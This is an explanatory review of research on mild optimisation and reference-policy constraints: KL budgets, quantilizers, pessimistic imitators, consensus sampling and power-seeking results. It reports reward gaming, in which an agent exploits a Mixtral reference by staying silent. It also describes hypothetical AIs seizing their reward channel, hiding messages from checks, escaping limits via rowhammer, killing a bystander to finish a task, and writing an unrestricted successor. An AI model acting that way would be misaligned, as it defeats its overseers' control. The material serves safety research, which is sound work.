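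Liu and colleagues also changed the objective. They train the AI against the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy, and they derive that worst case exactly:

gain in true reward ≥ r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G²)

For the quantilal payment policy, this raises the guaranteed gain from 0.64 to 0.86 standard deviations. Across five environments, their method had better worst-case results than the original and remained competitive on the true reward. But their worst-case figures exclude runs that reached states the reference never visits, where the possible loss has no limit. They also found no principled way to choose r when designers don't know the true reward.

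Rare disasters remain the hardest case for this approach. In the pandemic and glucose tasks, the discriminator detected no states that the reference policy had not visited, but Liu and colleagues suggest that it may have missed rare events. Their bound on its average error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so making the bound ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as much data. A designer worried about a one-in-a-million state needs an accurate ratio for that state, but the network has very few examples of it.

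### Many copies acting at once

The same arithmetic applies when many copies of an AI act at once. Suppose a million companies each use a copy to draft their quarterly plans, with a ratio cap of 10, and human buyers would ruin each company once in a million drafts. If one company's failure doesn't affect the others, this resembles Taylor's independent choices. The expected number of failures per quarter would be one with the human buyers and at most ten with the AI. More copies would raise both numbers, but the second would still be at most ten times the first, because the cap applies to each company's risk separately.

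The total matters more if a single copy could cause a disaster for everyone. To keep the chance of such a disaster below one in 1,000 across a million copies, each copy's risk must be below about one in a billion. With a cap of 10, the reference policy's own risk would have to be below about one in ten billion.

When a harm requires several copies of an AI to act together, the increase in its probability can compound across copies, as it does over time. MIRI gives the example of an AI told to make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. Suppose the market crashes if 20 large funds all sell on the same morning, and the human traders at each fund independently sell on half of all mornings. They would cause a crash about one morning in a million. If copies of one AI replace them, a cap of 2 on each copy lets it double its chance of selling, so all 20 can sell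 every morning.

Even perfect imitation by each copy may not keep crashes rare. If the copies react to the same news in the same way, each can sell on half of all mornings, as the traders did, but they will all sell on the same mornings. The market then crashes on each of those mornings, about 500,000 times as often as before.

To prevent this, the limit has to apply to how far the copies' joint behaviour departs from that of 20 independent traders. Dividing a shared cap of 100 equally would give each copy a cap of about 1.26, and the copies would have to make their choices independently. Someone would also have to see what all the copies were doing, which is difficult when they work for competing funds.

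## When the reference policy is a learned imitation

The guarantees so far use the buyers' exact probabilities, but in practice a company has to hold its AI close to an imitator trained on the buyers' past plans. The imitator can predict the buyers very well and still be a poor safeguard, because training and the safety limit measure closeness in opposite directions.

The safety limit averages over the AI's own actions, but training an imitator in effect minimises KL(buyers‖imitator), which averages over the buyers' plans. Training therefore barely penalises an imitator for giving a little probability to a plan the buyers never write.

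Cohen and colleagues use a two-outcome example to show what can follow. Suppose the buyers never draft a ruinous plan, the imitator drafts one 0.5% of the time, and the AI copies the imitator exactly.

| Divergence | Nats |
|---|---|
| KL(buyers‖imitator) | 0.005 |
| KL(AI‖imitator) | 0 |
| KL(AI‖buyers) | infinite |

The imitator is nearly perfect by the measure used in training, and the AI is as close to it as possible, yet the AI does something the buyers never do. Optimisation makes this worse: the AI could draft the ruinous plan every time under a KL budget of 5.3 nats, and half the time under a ratio cap of 100.

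Even a well-made imitator can have this fault. After 200 plans with no ruinous ones, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for cautious estimates, gives a 1 in 202 chance that the next plan is ruinous. More data lowers that estimate in familiar situations but may not in new ones.

### Why a careful imitator can't rule out odd behaviour

Cohen and colleagues analyse a Bayesian imitator. It starts with a large collection of models of the buyers, each with a prior weight. Whenever the buyers act, it multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model gave to the action, then rescales the weights so they add to 1. Its prediction is the weighted average of the models' predictions.

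Suppose one of those models predicts that the buyers will carry on as they always have. Another predicts the same until the company first pays in a foreign currency, after which they order nothing. If the company has never paid in a foreign currency, both models have predicted every past plan equally well, so the record can't change their relative weights. If the second model started with a thousandth of the other's weight, it still has a thousandth when the company makes its first foreign-currency payment.

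An odd model's starting weight depends on how simple the model is. Cohen and colleagues use Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every model a computer program can express. A program n bits long gets a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so ten extra bits cut a model's weight by a factor of about 1,000. "Order nothing" takes very few bits to describe, so a model that predicts it can start with a relatively high weight.

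### The main theorem

Suppose an AI is trying to maximise a score U, and an event E happens for the first time. The theorem concerns how much KL divergence from the imitator the AI needs in order to get nearly the highest possible score from then on. The proof has five steps:

1. Choose a target just below the best achievable expected score, and let π\* be a policy that a search program finds to beat it.
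2. For every model of the buyers, build a modified model that makes the same predictions until E happens and predicts π\* afterwards.
3. The modified model's program is at most Δ bits longer, where Δ covers the descriptions of E, U and the target, plus a fixed amount of code for the search.
4. The modified model therefore starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's weight. Since E had never happened before, the two have made identical predictions, and this ratio still holds.
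5. Added together, the modified models have at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. So the imitator gives any future sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that π\* gives it.

The log ratio can then never exceed Δ ln 2, and neither can its average:

KL(π\*‖imitator) ≤ Δ ln 2

(The published theorem divides by ln 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser limit that is also true.)

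If Δ is 100 bits, the AI needs at most 69 nats, and needs them only once. Spread over the next 100,000 actions, that is less than 0.0007 nats per action. The AI can also wait for a suitable event without using any of its budget, by imitating the imitator until then.

The bound doesn't depend on how the buyers behaved. Even if they have never done anything like π\* and never would, the imitator's training data can't rule it out in a situation the data doesn't cover.

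The target is the hardest part of Δ to interpret, because its description involves the probability that the imitator assigns to the entire history so far. Writing out that probability exactly could take many bits. But the proof allows a target that makes the relevant product a round number, and the length of the description then grows at most about as fast as the logarithm of the history's length.

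The theorem proves that a nearly optimal policy fits within a modest budget, but not that such a policy is harmful. Cohen and colleagues have in mind an AI that could get the most reward by seizing control of the system that delivers it and permanently setting the reward to its maximum. This AI's score is the sum of its rewards, which has a very short description. The AI would also have to be capable enough to find this strategy, and the theorem assumes that it is.

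### Why more data helps so slowly

As an imitator sees more of the buyers' work, fewer events are new to it. The AI then has to wait for an event with a longer description, so switching uses more of its budget. A safe budget can therefore grow only as fast as the complexity of the simplest event still to come. Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm of the logarithm.

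The passage of time is enough to prove it. The company's billionth order is unprecedented when it arrives, and the phrase "billionth order" is short. The strict result relies on milestones that may be too far away for any real AI to reach. But powers of ten are enough to illustrate the point, since the next one is at most ten times the current count, and going from the millionth order to the billionth only changes the exponent from 6 to 9.

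Cohen and colleagues see a practical parallel in self-driving cars, which keep encountering road conditions that are missing from enormous datasets. They conclude that developers who need an imitator as a reference policy should not try to approximate ideal Bayesian imitation.

This problem comes more from optimising against an imitator than from the imitator itself. An imitator running alone would seldom sample these odd behaviours, but an optimiser searches for them. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, examine six arguments that a very advanced imitator of humans would pose an extinction risk, and explain why they think all six are mistaken.

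### The experiment with a silent teacher

Solomonoff induction can't run on any real computer, so Cohen and colleagues also tested a language model, the base version of Mixtral 8x7B. It was close to the state of the art at the time and had learned only to predict text. Its training minimises the same divergence from the people who wrote the text, though it isn't explicitly Bayesian.

The experiment was a written conversation between a teacher and a student. Mixtral wrote the student's lines, and the agent wrote the teacher's. The agent had to stay close to what Mixtral would have written for the teacher. After each reply from the student, a small sentiment classifier gave the agent a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply was. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens, and the agent tried to maximise its total reward.

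Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual fixed penalty per token but couldn't find a setting that worked. Either the reward outweighed the penalty once the agent found a high-scoring strategy, or the penalty stopped the agent from learning at all. They built a hard limit into the network instead. At each token, the agent chose how much of its remaining KL budget to use, and the software blended its output with Mixtral's to use that amount. The total budget was 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

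With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. When the teacher was silent, the student usually was too, and the classifier gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Empty exchanges use very few tokens, so the agent could collect many of these scores before the conversation ended. It also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more of them. A budget of 10 nats was too little for it to change the spacing or reliably keep the student silent, but it still used almost all of that budget on moving towards silence.

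Most of the divergence from the reference policy came in the first few replies. After several blank lines from the teacher, Mixtral itself predicted more blank lines, so staying silent added almost no further divergence. This is the one-time increase that the theorem describes.

A budget of 10 nats would allow the agent to be silent every time only if at least one teacher in about 22,000 behaved that way under the reference. Cohen and colleagues did not count such cases in the data, but they find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher repeatedly saying nothing to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." They infer that the agent was more than 10 nats from the people behind the data, even though it stayed within 10 nats of Mixtral.

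Cohen and colleagues then doubled the conversations to 512 tokens and kept the total budget the same, which halved the divergence allowed per token. Even so, empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20, because the agent had more time left after the switch. They advise developers to track the total divergence over a conversation rather than the average per token.

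Finally, GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the first of the two teachers, with margins of error of two to five percentage points.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent against Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10-nat agent against Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% | 14.3% |

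More optimisation made the teacher worse and simpler. But the results come from only six agents, three for each budget, and the only judge was a language model. Cohen and colleagues trained a fourth agent with the 10-nat budget but discarded it because it earned much less reward than the others, which they took as a sign of insufficient optimisation. So the experiment shows what happens when optimisation succeeds but doesn't measure how often it succeeds.

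They also say they didn't test the theorem's assumption that nearly optimal policies are simple because they are optimal, which lets a short program search for them. The silence in the experiment is simple for other reasons and only happens to score well. The experiment also had no unprecedented event to trigger the switch, and a teacher being rude is far less serious than a catastrophe. The experiment does support the claim that an optimiser can use a small budget to push a real language model into a simple behaviour that people would rarely show.

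A comment on a forum post about the paper by Cohen and colleagues compares the result to adversarial images, in which tiny changes to a photograph make a classifier give almost any answer an attacker wants. Checking such images at several resolutions makes the attack harder. The commenter suggests doing the same with text, by checking whether a conversation looks normal in summary as well as token by token. A transcript of a teacher who never speaks, for example, would have a strange summary. The commenter says it would still need testing whether strange summaries also get low probabilities.

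### Taking the lowest plausible probability

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose using an imitator designed to underestimate the probabilities of actions. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) introduced this pessimistic imitator, which ranks its models of the demonstrator by weight. It keeps a model if that model's weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any of the models it kept.

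The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the leftover probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator what to do.

Suppose the company has its first cash crisis, and the imitator has two models left. Model A has 99% of the weight and model B has 1%.

| Action | Model A | Model B | Weighted average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renew the contracts | 60% | 50% | 59.9% | 50% |
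| Cut the orders | 40% | 30% | 39.9% | 30% |
| Order nothing | 0% | 20% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Ask the buyers | | | | 20% |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator uses the weighted average, so a KL budget of 6.2 nats would let an optimiser always order nothing. With the pessimistic imitator, no finite budget allows that.

The guarantee takes one line. If the true model of the buyers is among those kept, the lowest probability can't be higher than the buyers' own:

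imitator(a) ≤ buyers(a) for every action a, so KL(AI‖imitator) ≥ KL(AI‖buyers)

Any KL budget measured from this imitator is therefore at least as strict as the same budget measured from the buyers. The same is true of a ratio cap, because if an AI takes no action more than 100 times as often as the imitator does, it also takes no action more than 100 times as often as the buyers do.

The true model has to stay among those kept. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that if the true model has prior weight w, it stays forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. If w is one in a million and α is one in a billion, that probability is at least 99.9%.

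Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing the rule "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". The pessimistic imitator permits only actions that every plausible model allows, whereas an ordinary one permits any action it can't rule out. An optimiser held close to the pessimistic imitator may have no action that stays within the allowed distance, so it must be free not to act. Cohen and colleagues suggest scoring unfinished tasks as zero, which encourages the optimiser to act whenever it can, and having it ask a person whenever it can't.

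### How often it has to ask

An imitator that always asked for help would be perfectly safe and save nobody any work. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda therefore also limit the requests. If θₜ is the probability of asking at step t, and there are N possible actions, they prove that

expected sum of θₜ³ over all time ≤ N × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12)

Because the sum is finite, requests must become rarer, though they need not stop. For example, an imitator that asked with probability 1/√t at step t would satisfy this kind of limit. It would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps and keep asking forever at a falling rate.

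The limit is far too large to be reassuring. With ten actions and the values of α and w above, it is about 2 × 10³⁵, so the imitator could ask half the time for longer than any company will exist and still stay within it. Choosing a smaller α makes the imitator safer but raises the limit in proportion to 1/α³. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda don't know whether a tighter limit is possible. They argue informally that having the imitator watch the demonstrator for a while before starting would usually help, because it would raise the true model's weight.

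The paper's toy example did much better than the bound. An employee of a travel agency picks restaurant features for three fussy clients, partly at random, and a client quits on seeing strong evidence that someone is choosing differently. The imitator began with about half a million models of the employee. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, or for about 4% of the recommendations, and no client ever quit. But the set of models was small enough to list, and it included the true model of the employee.

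Earlier guarantees for imitators assumed that tasks restart, as if a driver got a new car after every crash. Without this assumption, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that if a bad event would be unlikely enough with the demonstrator always in charge, it stays unlikely with the imitator in charge, provided the world responds the same way to both. The bound is very loose, since it shrinks only with roughly the cube of the logarithm of the event's rarity.

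Other researchers have reached related results for agents that learn to earn rewards. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that most learning algorithms essentially try everything to see what works, which is acceptable only if no mistake is irreparable. It argues that AI in high-stakes uses should have a designated supervisor to ask for help. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) give an algorithm for environments with irreversible mistakes and infinitely many states. They prove that its average number of requests for help per step falls towards zero over time, as does its average regret, meaning the reward it loses relative to a benchmark. Their agent must be able to transfer what it learns between similar states.

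### Why there is no practical version

No one has used the pessimistic imitator as the reference policy for a real AI. It would have to keep track of every plausible model of human behaviour, which is impossible for models as complex as today's. Cohen and colleagues still described their proposal as theoretical when they published the paper at a conference in July 2025.

The obvious approximation is to train several imitators and use the lowest probability that any of them assigns to an action. Cohen and colleagues think this may be a step in the right direction but are reluctant to endorse it where a catastrophe is possible. The method would need a strong argument that the imitators together cover every relevant hypothesis about the demonstrator. If ten imitators learned from similar text in similar ways, all ten might assign the same small probability to the teacher staying silent.

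Even the ideal version needs the true demonstrator to be among its models, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda accept that this is often unrealistic when the demonstrator is a person. They consider it plausible that a good enough approximation would work, but they haven't proved it. They also have no general method for setting α, because the right value depends on the prior weight of a model that nobody can identify in advance.

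### Consensus sampling

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, start from a different assumption. They take k models and suppose that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. Their algorithm draws outputs as follows:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an output from it.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models gives to that output.
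3. Accept the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest figures divided by the average of all k.
4. If the output fails, start again. After R failures, abstain.

The chance of drawing a given output in one round is the average of all k probabilities. Multiplying it by the chance of acceptance gives the average of the s lowest, which can't exceed the average over the s safe models. Over R rounds, the probability of any harmful outcome is therefore at most R times its average under the safe models. The reference policy here is the average of the safe models, and the ratio cap of R holds without anyone having to identify which models are safe.

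Suppose the company buys three imitators from different firms, and someone has tampered with one so that it always drafts a ruinous plan. The other two each do so once in a million times. Picking an imitator at random would ruin the company a third of the time. Consensus sampling with s = 2 and R = 10 would ruin it at most once in 100,000 times.

With s = 1, the rule uses the lowest probability, as the pessimistic imitator does. One bad model could then make the algorithm abstain every time by giving zero probability to everything the others write. A larger s prevents this as long as most of the models are safe and the safe ones overlap. The overlap of two models is the sum, over all outputs, of the lower of their two probabilities. In the three-model example, if the two safe models overlap by 0.2, the algorithm abstains with probability at most 0.9^R, which is 35% for R = 10 and 12% for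 R = 20. More rounds make abstention less likely but loosen the cap. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other rule improves on this trade-off.

Consensus sampling was designed for harms that nobody can find by inspection, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary-looking image. In one test, two sources drew normal images from the same image model, while a third hid a fictitious 20-digit card number in each of its images. Picking a source at random would return a tampered image a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned no tampered images in 30 prompts at any setting. It abstained on 37% of prompts with R = 1 and on none with R = 4.

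That test was easy because the two safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped perfectly, and because the tampered source assigned all its probability to its own image, which made the image simple to reject. Kalai and colleagues call the test a sanity check.

Separately trained language models are much harder to combine. Their overlap can shrink exponentially with the length of the text, even when the models are harmless, and the algorithm would then almost always abstain. Yes-or-no questions and chemical formulas leave less room for the models to differ. For longer texts, Kalai and colleagues suggest building models around a small, trusted one. Larger models could give it short hints or check its answers, or developers could use it as a reference policy and train the larger models to stay close to it.

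The algorithm also doesn't help with faults that most of the models share. Kalai and colleagues expect it to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks, because an attacker would have to plant a backdoor in several models, while some jailbreaks get past the safety training of many models. The guarantee covers one prompt at a time, so the risk adds up over repeated use.

### Attempts to reduce abstention

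*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a version that never abstains. It remembers the outputs it rejected, and after R failures it returns one of them. The risk is then at most

R × average risk of the safe models + (1 − Z)^R × ρ

where Z is the chance that a single round accepts an output, and ρ is the chance that the fallback answer is harmful. The paper reports better safety and usefulness than the original algorithm in its experiments, at about the same speed. But if the models hardly overlap, the second term dominates. With Z = 0.001 and R = 10, the algorithm uses the fallback 99% of the time, and nothing in the formula keeps ρ small. The fallback also favours outputs to which the most confident models give a high probability, and one of those could be a tampered model promoting its own answer. In the cases where the original would have abstained, the new version mostly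 gives up the guarantee.

Another approach compares models one token at a time, because they have more in common on single tokens than over a whole text. *Defense via Consensus* (2026) uses this against subliminal learning, in which a model trained on another model's output picks up hidden traits, such as a fondness for one animal. The simplest rule gives each token the lower of two reference models' probabilities. An alternative takes the median of three probabilities, one from each reference model and one from a base model, and then rescales.

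For instance, if the base model gives a word a probability of 40% and the two references give it 60% and 50%, the median is 50%. If the references give it 60% and 10%, the median stays at the base model's 40%. The median departs from the base model only as far as both references agree. In tests on two models, the median rule abstained far less often than the minimum rule. With one model, the minimum rule abstained in or just after the name of an animal, where the two references had no possible next token in common.

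When a method works token by token, each rescaling can raise a token's probability above what the safe models would give it. These increases can multiply over a long text, as ratio caps do over a long sequence of actions.

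## What a restricted AI can still achieve and what can still go wrong

A ratio cap applies to every outcome, including the ones people want. If the reference policy solves a problem once in a billion tries, an AI with a cap of 1,000 solves it at most once in a million tries. Even an AI that could otherwise solve the problem reliably has to give some other answer nearly every time.

The designers could raise the cap, but the upper limit on the risk of disaster would rise by the same factor. Suppose the reference policy causes a disaster once in a million tries. The table shows the cap an AI needs to succeed half the time and the highest risk of disaster that this cap allows.

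| How often the reference succeeds | Cap needed | Highest risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| One try in 100 | 50 | 0.005% |
| One in 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.5% |
| One in a million | 500,000 | 50% |
| One in a billion | 500 million | no limit |

Keeping the cap low and trying more often doesn't help either. With a cap of 1,000, the one-in-a-billion problem takes about a million tries, and each try could carry a 0.1% risk of disaster. In the worst case, that is 1,000 disasters for every success, the same ratio as under the reference policy, because the cap lets both probabilities rise by the same factor. Similarly, a KL budget large enough to solve the problem every time, 20.7 nats, is more than enough to cause the disaster every time, which takes 13.8 nats.

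A restricted AI is therefore most useful for tasks where the reference policy already succeeds fairly often and very rarely causes a disaster. The buyers pool orders with another firm in 2% of their drafts, so an AI with a cap of ten can do so in up to 20%. Tasks where success is rarer are still worth attempting if failures are harmless. For example, a program that searches for mathematical proofs can discard a million wrong ones and lose only some computing time.

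*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-$N$ Inference-time Scaling* (2026) bounds how much true reward a restricted policy loses compared with any other policy. The bound grows as the other policy becomes more unusual under the reference. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the proxy score is typically off by 0.01. With the best setting of the penalty, the restricted policy loses at most about 0.18 compared with a policy that draws from the best tenth of the reference's outputs. Compared with one that draws from the best thousandth, the bound is slightly above 1, so it guarantees nothing.

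### Measuring optimisation in bits

An online essay from 2021 argues that a quantilizer is about as capable as a perfect optimiser that may output only log₂(1/q) bits. This is two bits when q is 0.25, and about 20 bits, or roughly four letters of text, when q is one in a million.

The optimiser can match the quantilizer by choosing from a fixed list of random draws from the reference policy and outputting the number of the draw it selects. If q is one in a million, the first seven million draws have a 99.9% chance of including at least one from the top millionth. A number up to seven million takes 23 bits, so a few bits more than 20 are enough.

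If the reference policy gives a strategy n bits long a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ, then the best 20-bit strategy has a probability of about one in a million. A quantilizer with q at or below that probability keeps only strategies that score at least as well as that one.

The essay concludes that quantilizers fail, because the researchers who proposed them had already considered restricting an AI's output and were mostly dissatisfied with the idea. But its argument is about the two agents' scores, not their safety. A reader replies that a quantilizer is only as safe or as clever as its reference policy allows.

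Almost all random motor commands would leave a humanoid robot twitching on the floor, so a quantilizer with random commands as its reference would need an extremely small q to make coffee. If one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ random command sequences made coffee, the quantilizer would need about 1,000 bits of selection, which is enough to pick out a short program that does something else entirely.

Suppose that people steer the robot with a joystick and manage to make coffee half the time. A quantilizer that keeps the best quarter of their attempts would succeed every time. One can think of this as a human imitator steered by a superintelligence that can output only two bits. If the superintelligence uses those bits to choose the best of four sampled attempts, the robot succeeds 94% of the time. A mistake that people make once in 10,000 attempts then happens at most four times in 10,000.

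Two bits are therefore plenty with a competent reference policy, but with a random one the AI may need 1,000 bits, and that many may be dangerous. The reader adds that the equivalence ignores how the system works inside. A superintelligence limited to two bits might still affect the world by a route that a limit on chosen actions doesn't cover, such as rowhammer, an attack that alters a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells.

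### When high scores come mostly from harm

Quantilizing works best when many actions score well and do little hidden harm, and only a few extreme ones score very high but do a lot of it. It works badly when doing harm is the main way to score well.

Suppose the company wants savings above 20%. Its buyers write a plan that saves this much once in 100,000 drafts, and nine in ten of those plans skip safety inspections. A quantilizer that keeps only these plans skips inspections 90% of the time. Its guarantee still holds, but it only limits the chance of skipped inspections to 90%. The problem is the score, so no value of q would reliably give the company both the savings and the inspections.

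Even with a reasonable score, q can be so large that most of the remaining actions are mediocre, or so small that only harmful ones remain. An alternative rule keeps every action whose score is within some percentage of the highest possible score. This excludes mediocre actions but is more likely to leave only harmful ones. Among the six purchasing plans, the highest forecast saving is 30%. A rule that kept plans within a tenth of that figure (27% or more) would leave only the plan with no spare parts.

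Designers can make a safe outcome more likely by capping the score and making sure there is a safe way to reach the cap. To get one paperclip, they could cap the score at one and leave steel, a furnace and robot arms within the AI's reach. Since people can see a safe way to make the paperclip, there are probably many similar ways. In the purchasing example, the company could count every saving above 8% as 8%. The rule would then keep the pooled orders as well as the ruinous plan, and an AI that picked between them in the same proportions as the buyers would ruin the company about once in 20,000 drafts. This depends on the plan people believe is safe actually being safe.

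Quantilizing does not address some kinds of error in a score. *Embedded Agency* presents it as a response to extremal Goodhart, where optimisation reaches unusual actions for which the score no longer tracks the goal. In causal Goodhart, the score and the goal are correlated, but neither causes the other. For example, people carry umbrellas when it rains, but carrying an umbrella doesn't make it rain. If the reference policy carries an umbrella on a tenth of all days, a quantilizer scored on carrying umbrellas could carry one every day without causing any more rain.

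### Gaining power as a way to score well

Money, computing power and control over other people help with most ambitious goals, so most high-scoring plans for such a goal may involve gaining power, even if the goal is limited. One critic of mild optimisation imagines an AI whose goal is to make only a few trillion paperclips. It could still conclude that people might shut it down, and that getting rid of them is the surest way to finish.

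In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) explain part of this tendency by counting goals. In their Pac-Man example, the character dies if it turns left into a ghost. If it turns right, it survives and can reach a cherry or an apple. Suppose a goal assigns 10, 5 and 0 points to death, the cherry and the apple in some order. Death is best in two of the six possible orders, and staying alive is better in the other four. This majority grows with the number of outcomes that survival leaves open.

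Turner and Tadepalli prove that the tendency doesn't require perfect optimisation. The agent only needs to be "retargetable", meaning that swapping the scores of outcomes can redirect its choice. Suppose n different swaps each turn every goal that leads to a smaller set of outcomes into a goal that leads to a larger set, and no two swaps produce the same goal. Then at least n times as many goals lead to the larger set as to the smaller one.

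In an online post with the same title, Turner lists quantilizers among the designs these theorems cover, but only those with a uniform prior over plans. That prior makes every plan equally likely, so the number of plans that gain power matters, whereas with a human reference policy only their total probability matters. If a trillion plans for taking over a bank make up a billionth of what the buyers write, a cap of 100 limits all of them together to one draft in ten million. The theorems also count every rearrangement of a goal equally, while designers would choose only a few of them.

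A human reference policy helps less if people can rarely do the task without extra power. *The murderous shortcut*, an online essay by Thomas Kwa, illustrates this with a simple model. An AI must build a tower of toy bricks, placing one at every step, while a person stands nearby. At each step, its reference policy does nothing half the time, places a normal brick a quarter of the time and places a wobbly brick a quarter of the time. With a probability of 10⁻²⁰, it presses a button that kills the person and also places a normal brick. Kwa assumes that the AI always finishes the tower but otherwise chooses actions in the same proportions as the reference policy, as a quantilizer does.

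In one version, wobbly bricks cause no trouble, so killing the person has little advantage and stays unlikely until the tower has close to 10²⁰ bricks. In the other version, the person knocks the tower over if the AI uses a wobbly brick. Killing the person then doubles the AI's chance of placing an acceptable brick at every later step, so the advantage grows exponentially. For a tower of 75 bricks, the AI kills the person more than 99% of the time. Kwa expects similar growth from real actions that increase an AI's power, such as copying itself onto 1,000 servers.

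These results depend on a reference policy that finishes the 75-brick tower only about once in 10⁴² tries, so an AI that always finishes needs a ratio cap of about 10⁴². With a cap of 1,000, the AI would kill the person less than once in 10¹⁵ tries, but it would practically never build the tower. A competent reference policy would remove most of the problem. If it placed normal bricks 99% of the time and wobbly ones otherwise, it would finish about 47% of towers, and an AI that always finished would kill the person about once in 10¹⁸ tries.

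### Choosing plans by safety criteria

If unsafe plans are common among those that achieve a goal, choosing one of those plans at random isn't enough to ensure safety. SatisfIA, a research project, gives the agent an acceptable range to stay within instead of a score to maximise. For example, an AI that manages the climate might have to keep warming between zero and two degrees without reducing global GDP. Many plans could meet such a goal, so the agent picks safer ones.

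*Aspiration-based designs*, the project's introduction, describes how the agent would do this. The agent predicts what it could still achieve after each possible action and compares this with its goal. It then rates the actions by general safety criteria and chooses at random among a few that seem fairly safe. The criteria include how much an action changes the environment, how novel it is, and how much power it gives the agent to alter the world.

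The introduction also points out that the number of complete policies grows exponentially with the number of states, so an agent in a complex environment can't rank them all as a simple quantilizer would. A researcher on the project adds that unsafe policies may not be rare enough for a uniformly random choice to avoid them. Basing the choice on human habits instead would make many unsafe policies rarer, but those habits provide little guidance on goals that people almost never achieve.

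Several of the safety criteria resemble reachability and attainable utility preservation, so they bring back the difficulties of effect penalties. The researcher doesn't think acceptable ranges are enough for safety. He would also want the AI to refuse tasks, such as making a trillion paperclips, that conflict with other people's goals, and he might require humans to approve the plans of the most powerful systems.

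### Trusted policies and successors

People have the most reason to trust a reference policy for work they have done many times without a disaster, such as ordering parts. An AI often has less to add on such work than on unsolved problems, for which there may be no record of safe behaviour to imitate. *Embedded Agency* doesn't say where else a trusted distribution could come from. Even where a record exists, a learned imitation adds its own errors.

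*Embedded Agency* also raises the concern that a quantilizer has no special reason to build more quantilizers. This matters most when an AI designs its own successor. A quantilizer ranks plans only by score, and a plan to build an unrestricted optimiser would usually score higher than a plan to build another quantilizer.

Suppose the company asks its AI to write its own replacement, with the habits of human engineers as the reference policy. The engineers would write another quantilizer 95% of the time and an unrestricted optimiser 5% of the time. The optimiser is forecast to save more, so at q = 0.05 the AI always writes the optimiser. The AI has obeyed its ratio cap of 20, but nothing limits the actions of the optimiser it wrote.

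The general bound on outcomes still holds, because the reference policy's risk includes any harm the engineers' own optimisers would cause. But if such an optimiser would certainly ruin the company, that risk is 5%, and the engineers are not a safe reference policy for this task. Engineers routinely build optimisers, so imitating people is weak protection here.

A successor that remains a quantilizer can also loosen the limit if it uses its predecessor as the reference policy. After three generations, each with a cap of ten, an action can be 1,000 times as likely as it was among the original engineers.

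In 2019, the only results *Embedded Agency* reported on how an agent can trust its successors were for limited designs, such as agents that accept any outcome above a threshold. *Aspiration-based designs* acknowledges that an agent could cause others to maximise something on its behalf, but leaves a rule against this outside the project's scope.

### Between too little optimisation and too much

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give an argument for limiting optimisation that does not depend on any particular task. They study objectives that score outcomes and ignore how the AI reached them. The designers fix the proxy score before the AI learns how the world works, and the AI then follows the policy with the highest expected score.

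Their definition of catastrophe depends on two values. The contemporary value is the best average result of any policy chosen without information about the world or about what people want. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained network would fall over and lie there, which is useless but does little harm. The primordial value is the best average result of a fully capable agent that pursues a goal unrelated to what people want. Such an agent might rearrange the world beyond recognition. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between these two values.

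In their example, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid. If it does nothing, the grid runs as before, and if it acts at random, it probably can't get a change accepted. A very capable agent that is scored on the number of outages and on simulated tests could do far more damage. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them and then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. This puts the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout.

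Designers can correct any one fault like this after they find it. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, ruling out all such faults in advance takes a great deal of information:

bits of information in the proxy score ≥ D / A

The information here is about what people want. A is the highest probability, averaged over the ways the world might be, that a capable agent could achieve for any particular outcome. D is the KL divergence, in bits, between two yes-or-no events, one with probability equal to the safety threshold and the other with probability equal to the primordial value plus half a standard deviation.

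Suppose there are a million sealed boxes of outcomes, and the AI will be able to open only one. The designers don't know which, so their score has to identify a good outcome in every box. If the threshold is 0.5 and the other probability is 0.001, the score needs about four bits per box, or about four million bits in total.

Four million bits fit in half a megabyte, so this example wouldn't make a safe score impractical. Marklund and colleagues expect the real figure to be vastly larger. They suggest that describing one outcome for a coding agent could take terabytes, and that the score might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But D depends on the information needed to find some safe outcome, which could be much less than the information needed to describe one fully.

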